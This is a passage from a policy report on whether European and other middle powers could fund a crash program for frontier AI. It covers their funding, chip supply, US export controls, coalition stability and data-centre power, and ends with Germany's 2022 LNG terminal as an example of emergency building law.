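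Germany had a program under way before the cut-off. Its Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, is running a €125 million competition to create at least three European frontier laboratories. In *Next Frontier AI*, SPRIND promises ten teams 24 months of compute and technical support, beginning in July 2026. SPRIND announced the plan in December 2025 and wants to develop a new kind of AI instead of competing in current language models, according to Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI*.

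The most prominent European project came nearly six months after the cut-off. On December 2, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. EFAI is a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment, according to the official announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it the European Future AI Lab and reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

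EFAI also seems to predate the cut-off. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a policy analysis, describes a nonprofit "European Frontier AI Initiative" that France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, its launch was delayed by at least eight months despite the June shock.

Other European plans involve larger sums. Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, reports that 19 EU countries want to put over €10 billion into industrial AI. *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (CNA, 2026) describes a still larger plan. The EU has also invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centers for training and running AI. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, values the project at €30 billion but finds that only about €1 billion has been committed.

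The table compares these plans with Leicht's rough estimate for a coalition that tried to reach the frontier. Some of the European sums may overlap.

| Plan | Date | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRIND competition | December 2025 | €125 million | At least three laboratories for new kinds of AI |
| Gigafactories | July 2026 | €30 billion sought, about €1 billion committed | Computing centers for many users |
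| Industrial AI project | September 2026 | Over €10 billion | AI for European industry |
| EU investment plan | November 2026 | €50 billion | AI and quantum computing |
| EFAI | December 2026 | Over €1 billion | A shared research laboratory |
| Leicht's coalition | Hypothetical | $500 billion over four years | A frontier model |

EFAI's initial funding is about 0.2 percent of Leicht's figure and would pay for roughly one month of the cluster that Anthropic rents from xAI. Even the €50 billion plan, which also has to pay for quantum computing, is only about a ninth of Leicht's figure.

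Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of French press coverage, puts EFAI's public computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running around the clock, whereas Leicht's project would need some three million chips.

Le Fil IA describes EFAI's task as studying new designs, such as models of the physical world, so EFAI isn't trying to copy the leading companies. A good new design might need far less compute, but Leicht considers this approach a long shot because a company with more chips and researchers would probably find such a design first. On the public record, the 18-day loss of access did not start a crash program anywhere. It gave new arguments to people who already wanted more European AI, and most of the money they have won so far is for other purposes.

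### Alternatives to a crash program

Governments also held back because they had cheaper options, such as negotiating for access to a frontier model. A deal with Washington or an American company gives a country that access immediately, for a small fraction of the cost of building such a model. Leicht thinks the best course for now is to combine such deals with attracting American investment, so that both sides depend on each other. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a broader arrangement in which Western governments would share standards for AI in return for shared access, possibly starting with the G7 group of rich democracies.

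The objection is that such a deal lasts only as long as Washington wants it to. The June directive covered all foreign nationals, including those in countries to which Anthropic had just extended Mythos, and American organizations regained access first. Leicht doubts that economic interest can bind an administration that acts on short notice for domestic reasons. A treaty would be stronger than a company's promise, but a government that relied on one would still want a fallback.

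Ward-Jackson's plan to pool leverage over the chip supply chain would cost little at first, because middle powers already own the assets. Leicht objects that this leverage is limited. A coalition that threatens to withhold Dutch lithography machines to protect its chip imports can't easily use the same threat to secure access to models. The threat also fails if one important supplier keeps selling.

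Other governments would rather focus on using AI well. Graylin and Rosenwasser compare AI to electricity and expect countries to succeed by spreading it widely and safely through their industries, whichever laboratory finishes first. If they're right, the €10 billion for industrial AI could do more for Europe than a frontier model. Some companies at a Paris summit in December took this approach. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that BMW, Siemens and the French developer Mistral will build models for designing vehicles and testing their safety.

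But the more a country uses foreign AI, the more a cut-off would harm it. Kahn thinks customers learned from the June episode not to rely on American frontier models for anything essential without a fallback. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Western companies that switch to them risk damage to their reputations and an American ban. Adoption also doesn't help if having the most advanced models turns out to decide wars, as Leicht worries it might.

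Governments could afford a crash program by sharing it. Leicht thinks no single middle power could raise $500 billion or withstand American pressure. Several governments together might do both, and they could combine British and Canadian researchers with Australian or Norwegian data center sites. The usual objection is that committees shrink shared programs. Leicht blames the European Commission for weakening both the gigafactories and the frontier initiative in this way, and thinks a half-sized project would be worse than none because it would produce another fast follower.

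The choice depends heavily on how often a government expects to be cut off, and for how long. Access deals and adoption make sense if interruptions are rare and short. If they become frequent, governments need a better fallback, and a shared program seems easier to justify. Leicht thinks countries that would refuse to join today might reconsider "after another Fable episode or two".

### Allies under American protection

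Narang's classification of nuclear strategies helps explain why American allies have been cautious. Japan, South Korea and many European countries are natural insurance hedgers, because they have reason to prepare in case the United States fails to protect them. Small laboratories and competitions like SPRIND's suit this strategy because they maintain skills at low cost without provoking Washington.

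A state can sprint only if others can't stop it, and no American ally clearly qualifies in AI. The United States could block chip sales, and Leicht expects it to also apply pressure through trade and security cooperation. An ally that went ahead would need something closer to sheltered pursuit, in which a major power tolerates the program. Leicht's plan depends on American officials tolerating it because they don't expect it to succeed, so that protection would weaken as the program's models improved.

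Allies that hedge with AI also depend more on the United States than nuclear hedgers do. Japan would still have the plutonium it stores at home if the American security guarantee failed. In AI, the United States supplies the protection, the best models and most of the chips, so a serious quarrel would give an ally its strongest reason to start a program and also take away much of what the program needed. An ally that takes this risk seriously has to get its chips before any quarrel, even though they lose value quickly.

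Domestic politics could also easily deadlock a democratic government over AI, as it did Sweden's over the bomb. Leicht expects AI to become more unpopular, and voters may not want to pay for a frontier model if frontier AI frightens them. A Gulf ruler could probably commit a sovereign wealth fund faster, but would still need American chips.

### How a coalition could come apart

The United States could undermine a coalition by offering one member a better deal. Leicht's example is Britain, which might receive large data center investments and a broad exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given how much they depend on American security guarantees, and would start a coalition with the EU, Canada and Australia.

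A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a few such offers could end the project. Suppose ten governments share a cost of $500 billion equally, and each values a successful frontier model at $200 billion. If all ten take part, the project has a 50 percent chance of success. Each departure lowers that chance by ten percentage points and spreads the cost over fewer members.

| Members | Cost to each | Chance of success | Expected gain from staying |
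|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 billion | 50% | $50 billion |
| 9 | $56 billion | 40% | $24 billion |
| 8 | $63 billion | 30% | −$3 billion |

Washington has to offer the first member something worth more than $50 billion to leave. The second leaves for less than half as much. The remaining eight then expect to lose money by staying, so they leave without an offer. Governments that foresee this may never join, in which case Washington wouldn't have to offer anything.

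Leicht's main remedy is for members to hand over most of their money, staff and computing capacity at the start, with no right to take it back. In the example, a member that had already paid its $50 billion would compare the offer with the model's full expected value of $100 billion. Luring away the first member would therefore cost twice as much, and even after two departures the others would each expect $60 billion from staying. The difficulty is getting parliaments to pay so much before seeing any results.

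Ownership can work similarly. Leicht would give each government shares in the laboratory, as European states hold shares in the aircraft maker Airbus, and restrict early sales of those shares, so that a government that left would lose its investment. Countries outside the core group could buy guaranteed access to the models but would not get a full vote. Leicht would also have each member appoint a "project czar" of ministerial or similar rank to deal with domestic problems before they became a reason to leave. A new government could still break its predecessor's promise, but these measures would make that expensive.

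### Telling a crash program from an announcement

Governments often announce AI programs, so a better sign of a crash program is how much money a parliament has appropriated or a fund has paid in, which is the first thing to check. In the gigafactory call, for example, up to €10 billion is supposed to come from the EU and national governments, and ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) lists an expected private share of at least €20 billion. The roughly €1 billion that Stan counts as committed is about 3 percent of the total. Some announced figures are forecasts of economic effects rather than budgets. At the Paris summit, the French presidency said that the eight companies' projects could raise European GDP by up to €150 billion a year.

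Capacity targets also need careful reading. In September, a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager called for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). The goal is ambitious enough for a crash program, but the group has no power to fund it.

Emergency law is stronger evidence because it takes something away from people. Leicht's plan would have governments take over public supercomputers from the scientists who use them, absorb existing AI companies and guarantee private investments. This would require new powers, and probably exemptions from the usual rules on borrowing and building permits. Scientists would complain about losing the computers and residents would complain about data centers, so observers could learn something from the protests even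 if the government said little.

Advisers are easy to mistake for leaders because they can lend a project credibility without being able to hire anyone. EFAI's advisory committee, for example, includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of a Polish research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). A crash program would need a director who controls the budget. Leicht recommends recruiting the founding team first, since good researchers judge a laboratory by who runs it. Well-known researchers leaving American companies for a state-backed project would suggest that they had seen a convincing offer.

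Chip orders are probably the best single sign of a crash program. They tie up large sums, and a government has little reason to order hundreds of thousands of leading chips for show. Rented capacity and purchases through private companies are harder to trace, so a program could be under way without a visible order. But a program on Leicht's scale could not stay hidden for long, because it would have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia, and the US government would probably know about the order before the first delivery.

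## Obtaining the chips

Most of the chips a crash program would want are already running in data centers that belong to others. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The table lists the five ways a government outside the frontier can get its own compute, in order of speed. The delays are rough judgments and assume that buildings and power are ready.

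| Source | Delay | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputers | Days to weeks | 24,000 chips in Germany's JUPITER, 6,128 in Japan's ABCI 3.0 |
| Rented chips | Weeks to months | Whatever owners will give up at the price offered |
| Foreign-owned chips on the state's soil | Weeks, after a legal seizure | About two gigawatts of AI data centers in all of Europe, including European-owned ones |
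| New purchases | One to two years | 27,500 of Nvidia's newest chips in Japan's current order |
| Domestic manufacture | Four years or more | Almost nothing before then |

### How much compute each country has

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, so a newer chip counts for more than one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) had 79,000 combined.

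These figures come from Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers and cover only large clusters that researchers could identify, so they are not national totals. Each cluster is counted in the country where it is located, regardless of who owns or uses it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, about twelve times the three figures combined. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU processors in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice what the Oxford blueprint counted for the United States a year earlier.

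The shares are more useful than the totals if the database misses clusters at a similar rate everywhere. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead tracks chips through customs records and adds China's own production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* groups chips by owner. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, measures data centers by their electrical power.

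| What the figures count | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers by location, October 2025 (Abecassis and colleagues) | 78% | 17% | 6% for the rest of the G7 |
| AI compute delivered since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% for all other countries |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% for five companies | Just over 5% | The rest, including smaller American owners |
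| AI data centers by power (Europe 2031) | No current figure | About 11% | About 5% for Europe |

Smuggling may explain much of the gap between China's 5 percent share of computing capacity and its 10 percent share by power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate to what Chinese companies openly own raises China's share of capacity to about 9 percent. Another reason for the gap is that China's chips use more electricity for the same work.

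Based on the customs figures, perhaps three million H100-equivalents are in countries other than the United States and China. This compute is spread across dozens of countries, and American cloud companies own a good part of it, though a single government could do a great deal with the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that introduced the database, finds that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing countries, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputers.

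### Public supercomputers and rented chips

A government can take over its own supercomputers almost at once. JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany, has 24,000 Nvidia chips that are roughly as fast as the H100, though Germany would have to persuade its European partners, who paid for half of the machine. Japan's public supercomputer has 6,128 similar chips, according to the OECD's entry on *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026).

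JUPITER could repeat the final training of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI puts at 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, in about a week. Matching the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations estimated for xAI's Grok 4 would take it about 20 months. ABCI 3.0 would need about four weeks for the Kimi run and more than six years for the Grok run. These are rough estimates. A chip of this generation performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a good training team gets perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, which gives JUPITER about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> useful operations a day.

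If experiments took another nine times as much compute, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests, an effort on Kimi's scale would occupy JUPITER for about ten weeks. Public supercomputers could therefore support an adequate substitute if the team were as skilled as Moonshot's, but they could not support a frontier program.

Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that existing and planned machines, pooled among middle powers, would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would need much more investment. Their mid-term case relies on five European gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. The EU opened bidding for them only in July 2026, so that date now looks unachievable.

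Renting is the next quickest option. Leicht budgets $25 billion for rented chips and requisitioned supercomputers to use until a coalition's own clusters are ready. At the price Anthropic pays xAI, that would rent one very large cluster for 20 months. But xAI could offer a cluster of that size only because it had decided to rent out compute instead of using it all for its own models. A program could probably rent tens of thousands of chips on the open market, but to rent hundreds of thousands, it would need another owner to make the same decision.

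The owner's government can also restrict how customers use rented chips. In April 2026, American rules still generally let Chinese companies use restricted chips through data centers abroad, according to Epoch AI's analysis of smuggling. In August the US Commerce Department moved to block this, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *U.S. Cloud Export Controls* (2026). The US could apply a similar rule to a middle power. Abecassis and colleagues would accept rented compute at the start of a program but warn that it creates serious vulnerabilities over time.

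### Hosting chips is not commanding them

A country may have many more chips on its territory than its government owns. Europe 2031 expects Europe's AI data centers to reach about two gigawatts by the end of 2026, enough to power about a million Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is about a third of what Leicht's whole project would need, so seizing chips looks attractive in theory.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) explain why such counts mislead. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record both where suppliers are headquartered and where the work takes place. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but only one is produced or operated in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one element, while four are produced or operated in Vietnam. They point out that neither kind of link gives the government control.

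If a state seized a cluster, the owner could cancel administrator access from abroad. Without spare parts, the cluster would keep running but would soon start to shrink as chips failed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faults in the chips or their memory caused about half of them.

The Gulf monarchies face a milder form of the same problem, because they host large clusters with U.S. approval. In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls its first gigawatt the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the consortium, which includes American partners. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims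 to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts were still expected to start operating that year. The first stage has therefore taken at least 17 months, even with American support.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) also needed American permission to import the chips. The US loosened its controls on July 10, 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. Under the new rule, the US promises to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX still has to apply for licences, and a less friendly administration could review the applications differently.

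Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42, the UAE's leading AI company, may buy the most advanced processors without limit but must become an American company within nine months. If it complies, it will answer to American authorities before most of the campus is running, so the UAE will host more chips but have less control over them.

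Qatar may import up to 300,000 chips through 2028, according to *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by the technology company iFynx. Of these, 200,000 are for data centers run by American companies and 100,000 for the Qatari company Qai. A count by territory would attribute all 300,000 to Qatar, but its government could perhaps direct only Qai's 100,000, and only while it stayed on good terms with Washington.

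Hosting gives a country some influence. Essaid (2026) suggests in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. American companies with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi have a reason to lobby for good relations. Their lobbying helps the host country bargain for access to models, but it doesn't let the government reassign the chips to a rival program.

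### New orders and the supply chain behind them

Japan is now buying chips for a national project. In July 2026 the company Noetra agreed with Nvidia to build a 140-megawatt center with 27,500 chips of the new Rubin generation, according to NVIDIA (2026). Noetra's core investors are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, and Japan's industry ministry supports the project. The research firm IDC (2026) puts the center's theoretical performance at at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0. Since ABCI's chips calculate about as fast as an H100, this is roughly 184,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than double the blueprint's figure for six G7 countries together, but only about 1 percent of the world stock that Stanford HAI reports.

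The announcement gave no date for the center to open. Tom's Hardware expects a phased start, because Nvidia's suppliers were not due to begin making Rubin systems in volume until the second half of 2026. JUPITER is a guide to the usual pace. Its buyers signed the contract in October 2023 and inaugurated the machine in September 2025. A crash program could pay to go faster, and it seems possible to get a first cluster working within a year of ordering it, but two years is a safer assumption for a large cluster.

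An order on Leicht's scale would also have to compete with many existing orders. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had a $500 billion backlog of orders for 2025 and 2026, and that Nvidia's chief executive later said the backlog had grown. Leicht's three million Blackwell-class chips are roughly seven million H100-equivalents, or about 40 percent of the stock that Stanford HAI counts, although the project would buy them over four years while production grows quickly.

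Several industries would have to expand to shorten the queue for AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, along with almost every other leading AI chip. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with ASML's lithography machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. A packaging plant mounts the processor and memory together, and server makers add the networking and cooling.

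A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) therefore tracks processors, memory and packaging separately. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of component costs. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Buildout* (2026), TSMC has doubled its pace of factory construction and has about 20 factories under way, which is straining equipment makers.

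Europe 2031 concludes that the supply chain is already running near capacity, so extra chips for Europe would mean fewer for someone else. In its ambitious scenario, where Europe reaches 15 percent of world compute by 2031, most of the difference comes out of the American share. Much of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031, even if Europe had decided in 2026.

Chipmakers can switch production between customers much faster than they can expand it. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips for China by early March 2026, when it stopped to wait for Beijing's approval. It moved the capacity to Rubin chips for American buyers, then announced in mid-March that it would resume making H200s, according to the Institute for Progress. A middle power could benefit from a similar switch only if Nvidia chose to prioritize its order and Washington allowed it.

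### Making chips at home

Japan's best hope of making its own leading chips is Rapidus, a state-backed company founded in 2022. It is building a factory in Hokkaido to make 2-nanometer chips with technology from IBM, and has aimed for mass production in 2027. On that schedule, a program that started at the end of 2026 might get its first Japanese chips in its second year.

Rapidus's first chips would be too few for a cluster, because a new production line usually starts with low volumes and many defects. Someone would also have to design an AI processor for Rapidus's process, obtain memory and packaging for it, and write software good enough for researchers to use. Rapidus might help a program that runs for five years or more, but it could contribute very little to one that has to succeed in two.

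The plant in Dresden will make 12- to 28-nanometer chips for cars and industrial machines, whereas current AI processors need processes of about 3 to 5 nanometers. TSMC owns 70 percent of the plant, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP share the rest. They broke ground in August 2024 and plan to start production by the end of 2027. The plant could supply some simpler parts for servers, but even in a crash program it won't make AI processors unless TSMC installs different equipment.

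China has tried hardest to do without Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Japan and Europe could eventually do better, since they can buy the advanced lithography machines that China cannot. But they would start without most of Huawei's advantages, which include years of experience, a large home market and a working AI chip.

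### What Washington can block

The US Commerce Department's power to control chip exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can require a licence based on the destination, the buyer or the intended use, attach conditions to it, and revoke it. Under its foreign direct product rule, the department can also control chips that factories abroad make with American technology or equipment. The rule covers TSMC's leading chips and could cover Rapidus's.

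The US government can restrict chip exports very quickly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which halted sales without a new law or public consultation. It could similarly require a licence for sales to a state-backed laboratory in Tokyo or Berlin.

As of December 2026, US export controls vary widely by buyer. Companies in Japan and Germany have generally been able to buy leading chips without individual licences. The UAE and Qatar buy on negotiated terms. China can import some H200 chips, but exporters must show that the sales won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. If Washington extended that condition to allies, an allied program would find it hard to meet because the supply chain is near its limit.

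An ally could get worse terms than China. Leicht observes that American officials hesitate to cut China off because a ban would push Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Few expect a ban to have that effect in Europe or Canada. But Nvidia wants many customers and has influence in Washington, which Leicht considers the strongest asset a middle-power program would have.

The size of the backlog weakens that argument. Nvidia loses little when it loses a foreign buyer, as long as American companies will take every chip it can make. It might still object to protect its long-term business or to avoid depending on a few huge customers. But those are weaker motives than an immediate loss of sales, and the American developers next in the queue would lobby for the ban.

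A program that Washington had cut off from chips could turn to smugglers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers. But this took two years and used networks of intermediaries that a government in Tokyo or Berlin doesn't have. American policymakers are also considering ways to verify each chip's location, which would make smuggling harder.

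### Withholding machines, materials or memory

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" to deter the United States from cutting off chip sales to the project. If it did so, the coalition would stop supplying lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory. Nvidia would then press Washington to give way, either because American chip production had suffered or because Nvidia feared it soon would. Leicht thinks the demand is modest enough to succeed, because Washington would only have to let existing sales continue.

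Some supply cutoffs would affect chip production sooner than others. TSMC's existing lithography machines would keep working, so an embargo on new ones would mostly slow the growth of production a year or more later. ASML could disrupt production sooner by withholding spare parts and engineers. A halt in memory deliveries could delay finished chips within weeks, and a halt in deliveries of specialized chemicals would take effect as stocks ran down. An American ban would stop the project's deliveries immediately.

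How quickly a threat to withhold supplies would take effect therefore depends on which countries join the coalition. The Netherlands controls ASML's exports, and Germany makes the mirrors and lasers inside its most advanced machines. Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and South Korea makes most of the memory. Leicht's initial coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia could withhold lithography equipment, which would take the longest to have an effect, but not memory, which would have an effect quickly. Withholding lithography equipment would first hurt TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on the United States for its defense.

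In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan put pressure on South Korea by tightening controls on exports of three chemicals used in chips and displays. South Korean factories kept running while their owners looked for other suppliers and developed substitutes at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A longer and complete embargo would have done more harm, but it would also have given South Korea a stronger reason to replace Japanese suppliers permanently.

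Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it added controls on some older ones. Ward-Jackson has a low opinion of ASML as leverage because of the negotiations over these controls. However, the Dutch negotiated without a coalition and never threatened to withhold machines from factories that supply American companies, so their experience is weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a united threat.

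The Netherlands gave up sales in one of ASML's largest markets to satisfy the United States, an ally on which it still depends for security and trade. This suggests how Washington would try to put pressure on the Dutch again. The United States could also block parts that ASML needs to make and repair its lithography machines, because ASML builds their light sources at a subsidiary in San Diego.

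## Building data centres and supplying them with power

A crash program can use its chips only once they have a building, electricity, cooling and a network. If any of these is late, the expensive chips sit unused and lose value. Electricity usually takes the longest.

### What a cluster needs on site

A large data centre takes electricity from the grid at high voltage. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and other equipment distributes the power to racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. A site that can't get enough from the grid can generate its own electricity, called behind-the-meter power, usually with gas turbines. Batteries keep the machines running through short interruptions and smooth the swings in demand when thousands of chips start and stop together.

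Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Liquid or air carries the heat from the chips to chillers, cooling towers or banks of fans, which release it outdoors. Optical cables and switches link the chips, which have to exchange results constantly during training. The building itself is fairly simple. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation.

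The largest data centres now draw about as much power as a big city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. San Diego, by comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. IT power covers only the computing hardware, and cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 40 percent to a site's peak demand.

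Leicht's coalition project would have 3 million chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts, or 1.7 to 2 kilowatts per chip with everything included, which looks low. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the first 110,000 chips at that data centre needed about 210 megawatts for their servers alone, or 1.9 kilowatts each. Total IT power was about 239 megawatts, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip, and cooling would raise that to between 2.6 and 3 kilowatts. At that rate, Leicht's project would need 8 to 9 gigawatts.

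Newer chips do more work but draw more power. Japan's planned Noetra data centre would have 140 megawatts for 27,500 Rubin chips, or about 5 kilowatts each, though some of that power may be spare capacity. A government should therefore plan its power supply around a particular chip.

### What a year's delay costs

In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which estimates what the same 100-megawatt AI data center would be worth over its life in ten countries, including Germany and the UAE but not Japan. Its financial model counts construction, chips, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue over twelve years, then adds a value for the business at the end of that period. It assumes that the owner replaces the chips every four years and that customers pay the same prices everywhere. For each country,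 it averages the values of a center that starts on its own gas power and one that waits for the grid.

The main finding is that, of the costs that vary by location, "time to power" (the wait until a center can start running) matters most. A one-year delay would cost an American center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its value. The table compares this with other setbacks.

| Change to a 100-megawatt American center | Loss of value |
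|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

These are losses to an investor, mostly from delayed revenue. A state trying to catch up would care more about the lost time. In the starting example of the compute formula, one more year of construction adds 2.6 years to the catch-up time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical wait at 22 months in the UAE and 42 in Germany. If a program had to accept those waits, the 20-month difference would add more than four years to the catch-up time.

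The frontier also advances during construction. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a site designed to match the record at the start of construction would open with about a ninth of the record capacity if it took 22 months to build, and one sixty-fourth if it took 42. The pace will probably slow, since Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest under construction, should have only about twice New Carlisle's current power when it is completed in 2028.

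A crash program can afford to pay heavily to build data centres faster, but this helps only if suppliers have the equipment to sell. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of a data centre's capital cost, so paying double for everything else would raise the total by only a fifth.

The waiting times are rough estimates. Those for countries outside the United States are rated moderate to low confidence in the model and rest on a few projects in each country. The waits are usually measured from when a company announces a project, so they leave out the earlier search for land and planning permission. They end at first operation, and the model allows another year to reach the full 100 megawatts.

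### Which delays a government can remove

An emergency law can remove regulatory delays, but it can't make factories produce equipment immediately. The waiting times in the table are from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

| Cause of delay | Typical wait | What emergency law can do |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and environmental reviews | Two weeks for Abilene's first turbine permit, far longer in many places | Shorten or waive them |
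| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | Two to three years in Texas, five to seven elsewhere in the United States | Put the program first and let it connect before grid upgrades finish |
| Objections and lawsuits | Months to years | Shorten deadlines and limit appeals |
| Large gas turbines | Two to three years or more | Take turbines from other buyers |
| Large transformers | Over two years on average in North America, up to five | Take transformers from other buyers |
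| Skilled workers | Varies | Move them from other projects and speed up visas |

Grid connection queues overstate demand because companies often file speculative or duplicate requests. Industry insiders report that developers drop two-thirds of data centre requests when they have to pay. A government could clear many of the speculative and duplicate requests without building anything.

A state could also connect a data centre on condition that it uses less power when the grid is strained. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could connect about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if these cut their demand 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. This arrangement suits training clusters better than services used by the public, because operators can save a training run's progress, pause it for a few hours and then resume.

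Equipment is harder to get. GE Vernova, one of the three leading makers of large gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines are quicker to get, but their supply is tightening too. Germany and Japan have an advantage because the other two leading makers, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, are based there. Either government could order its manufacturer to serve the program first, but the manufacturer would then have to break contracts with other customers, some of them in allied countries.

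Skilled labor is similarly limited. A government can pull electricians and grid engineers off other projects, but it can't train new ones within a year.

### Germany's first LNG terminal

Germany's response to the 2022 gas shock shows how emergency law can speed up the building of energy infrastructure. On February 27, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced two terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to German History in Documents and Images. The first opened at Wilhelmshaven on December 17, 293 days after the announcement.

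The companies that built Germany's first LNG terminal, in Wilhelmshaven, prepared the application documents in spring 2022, drove the first pile on May 5 and began laying the pipeline in August. The new jetty was ready in November, according to the companies' statement, OGE's *First German LNG Terminal to Open in Wilhelmshaven* (2022). Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time* reports that construction took 194 days.

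Parliament passed a special law for these projects, dated May 24. Under the version amended in 2023 (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases*, 2022), authorities must skip the environmental impact assessment for a floating terminal if faster approval would help prevent or manage a gas crisis. The public has one week to inspect the plans and another week to object. Builders may start before their application is complete, and authorities can decide up to two years later how the builders must compensate for damage to nature.

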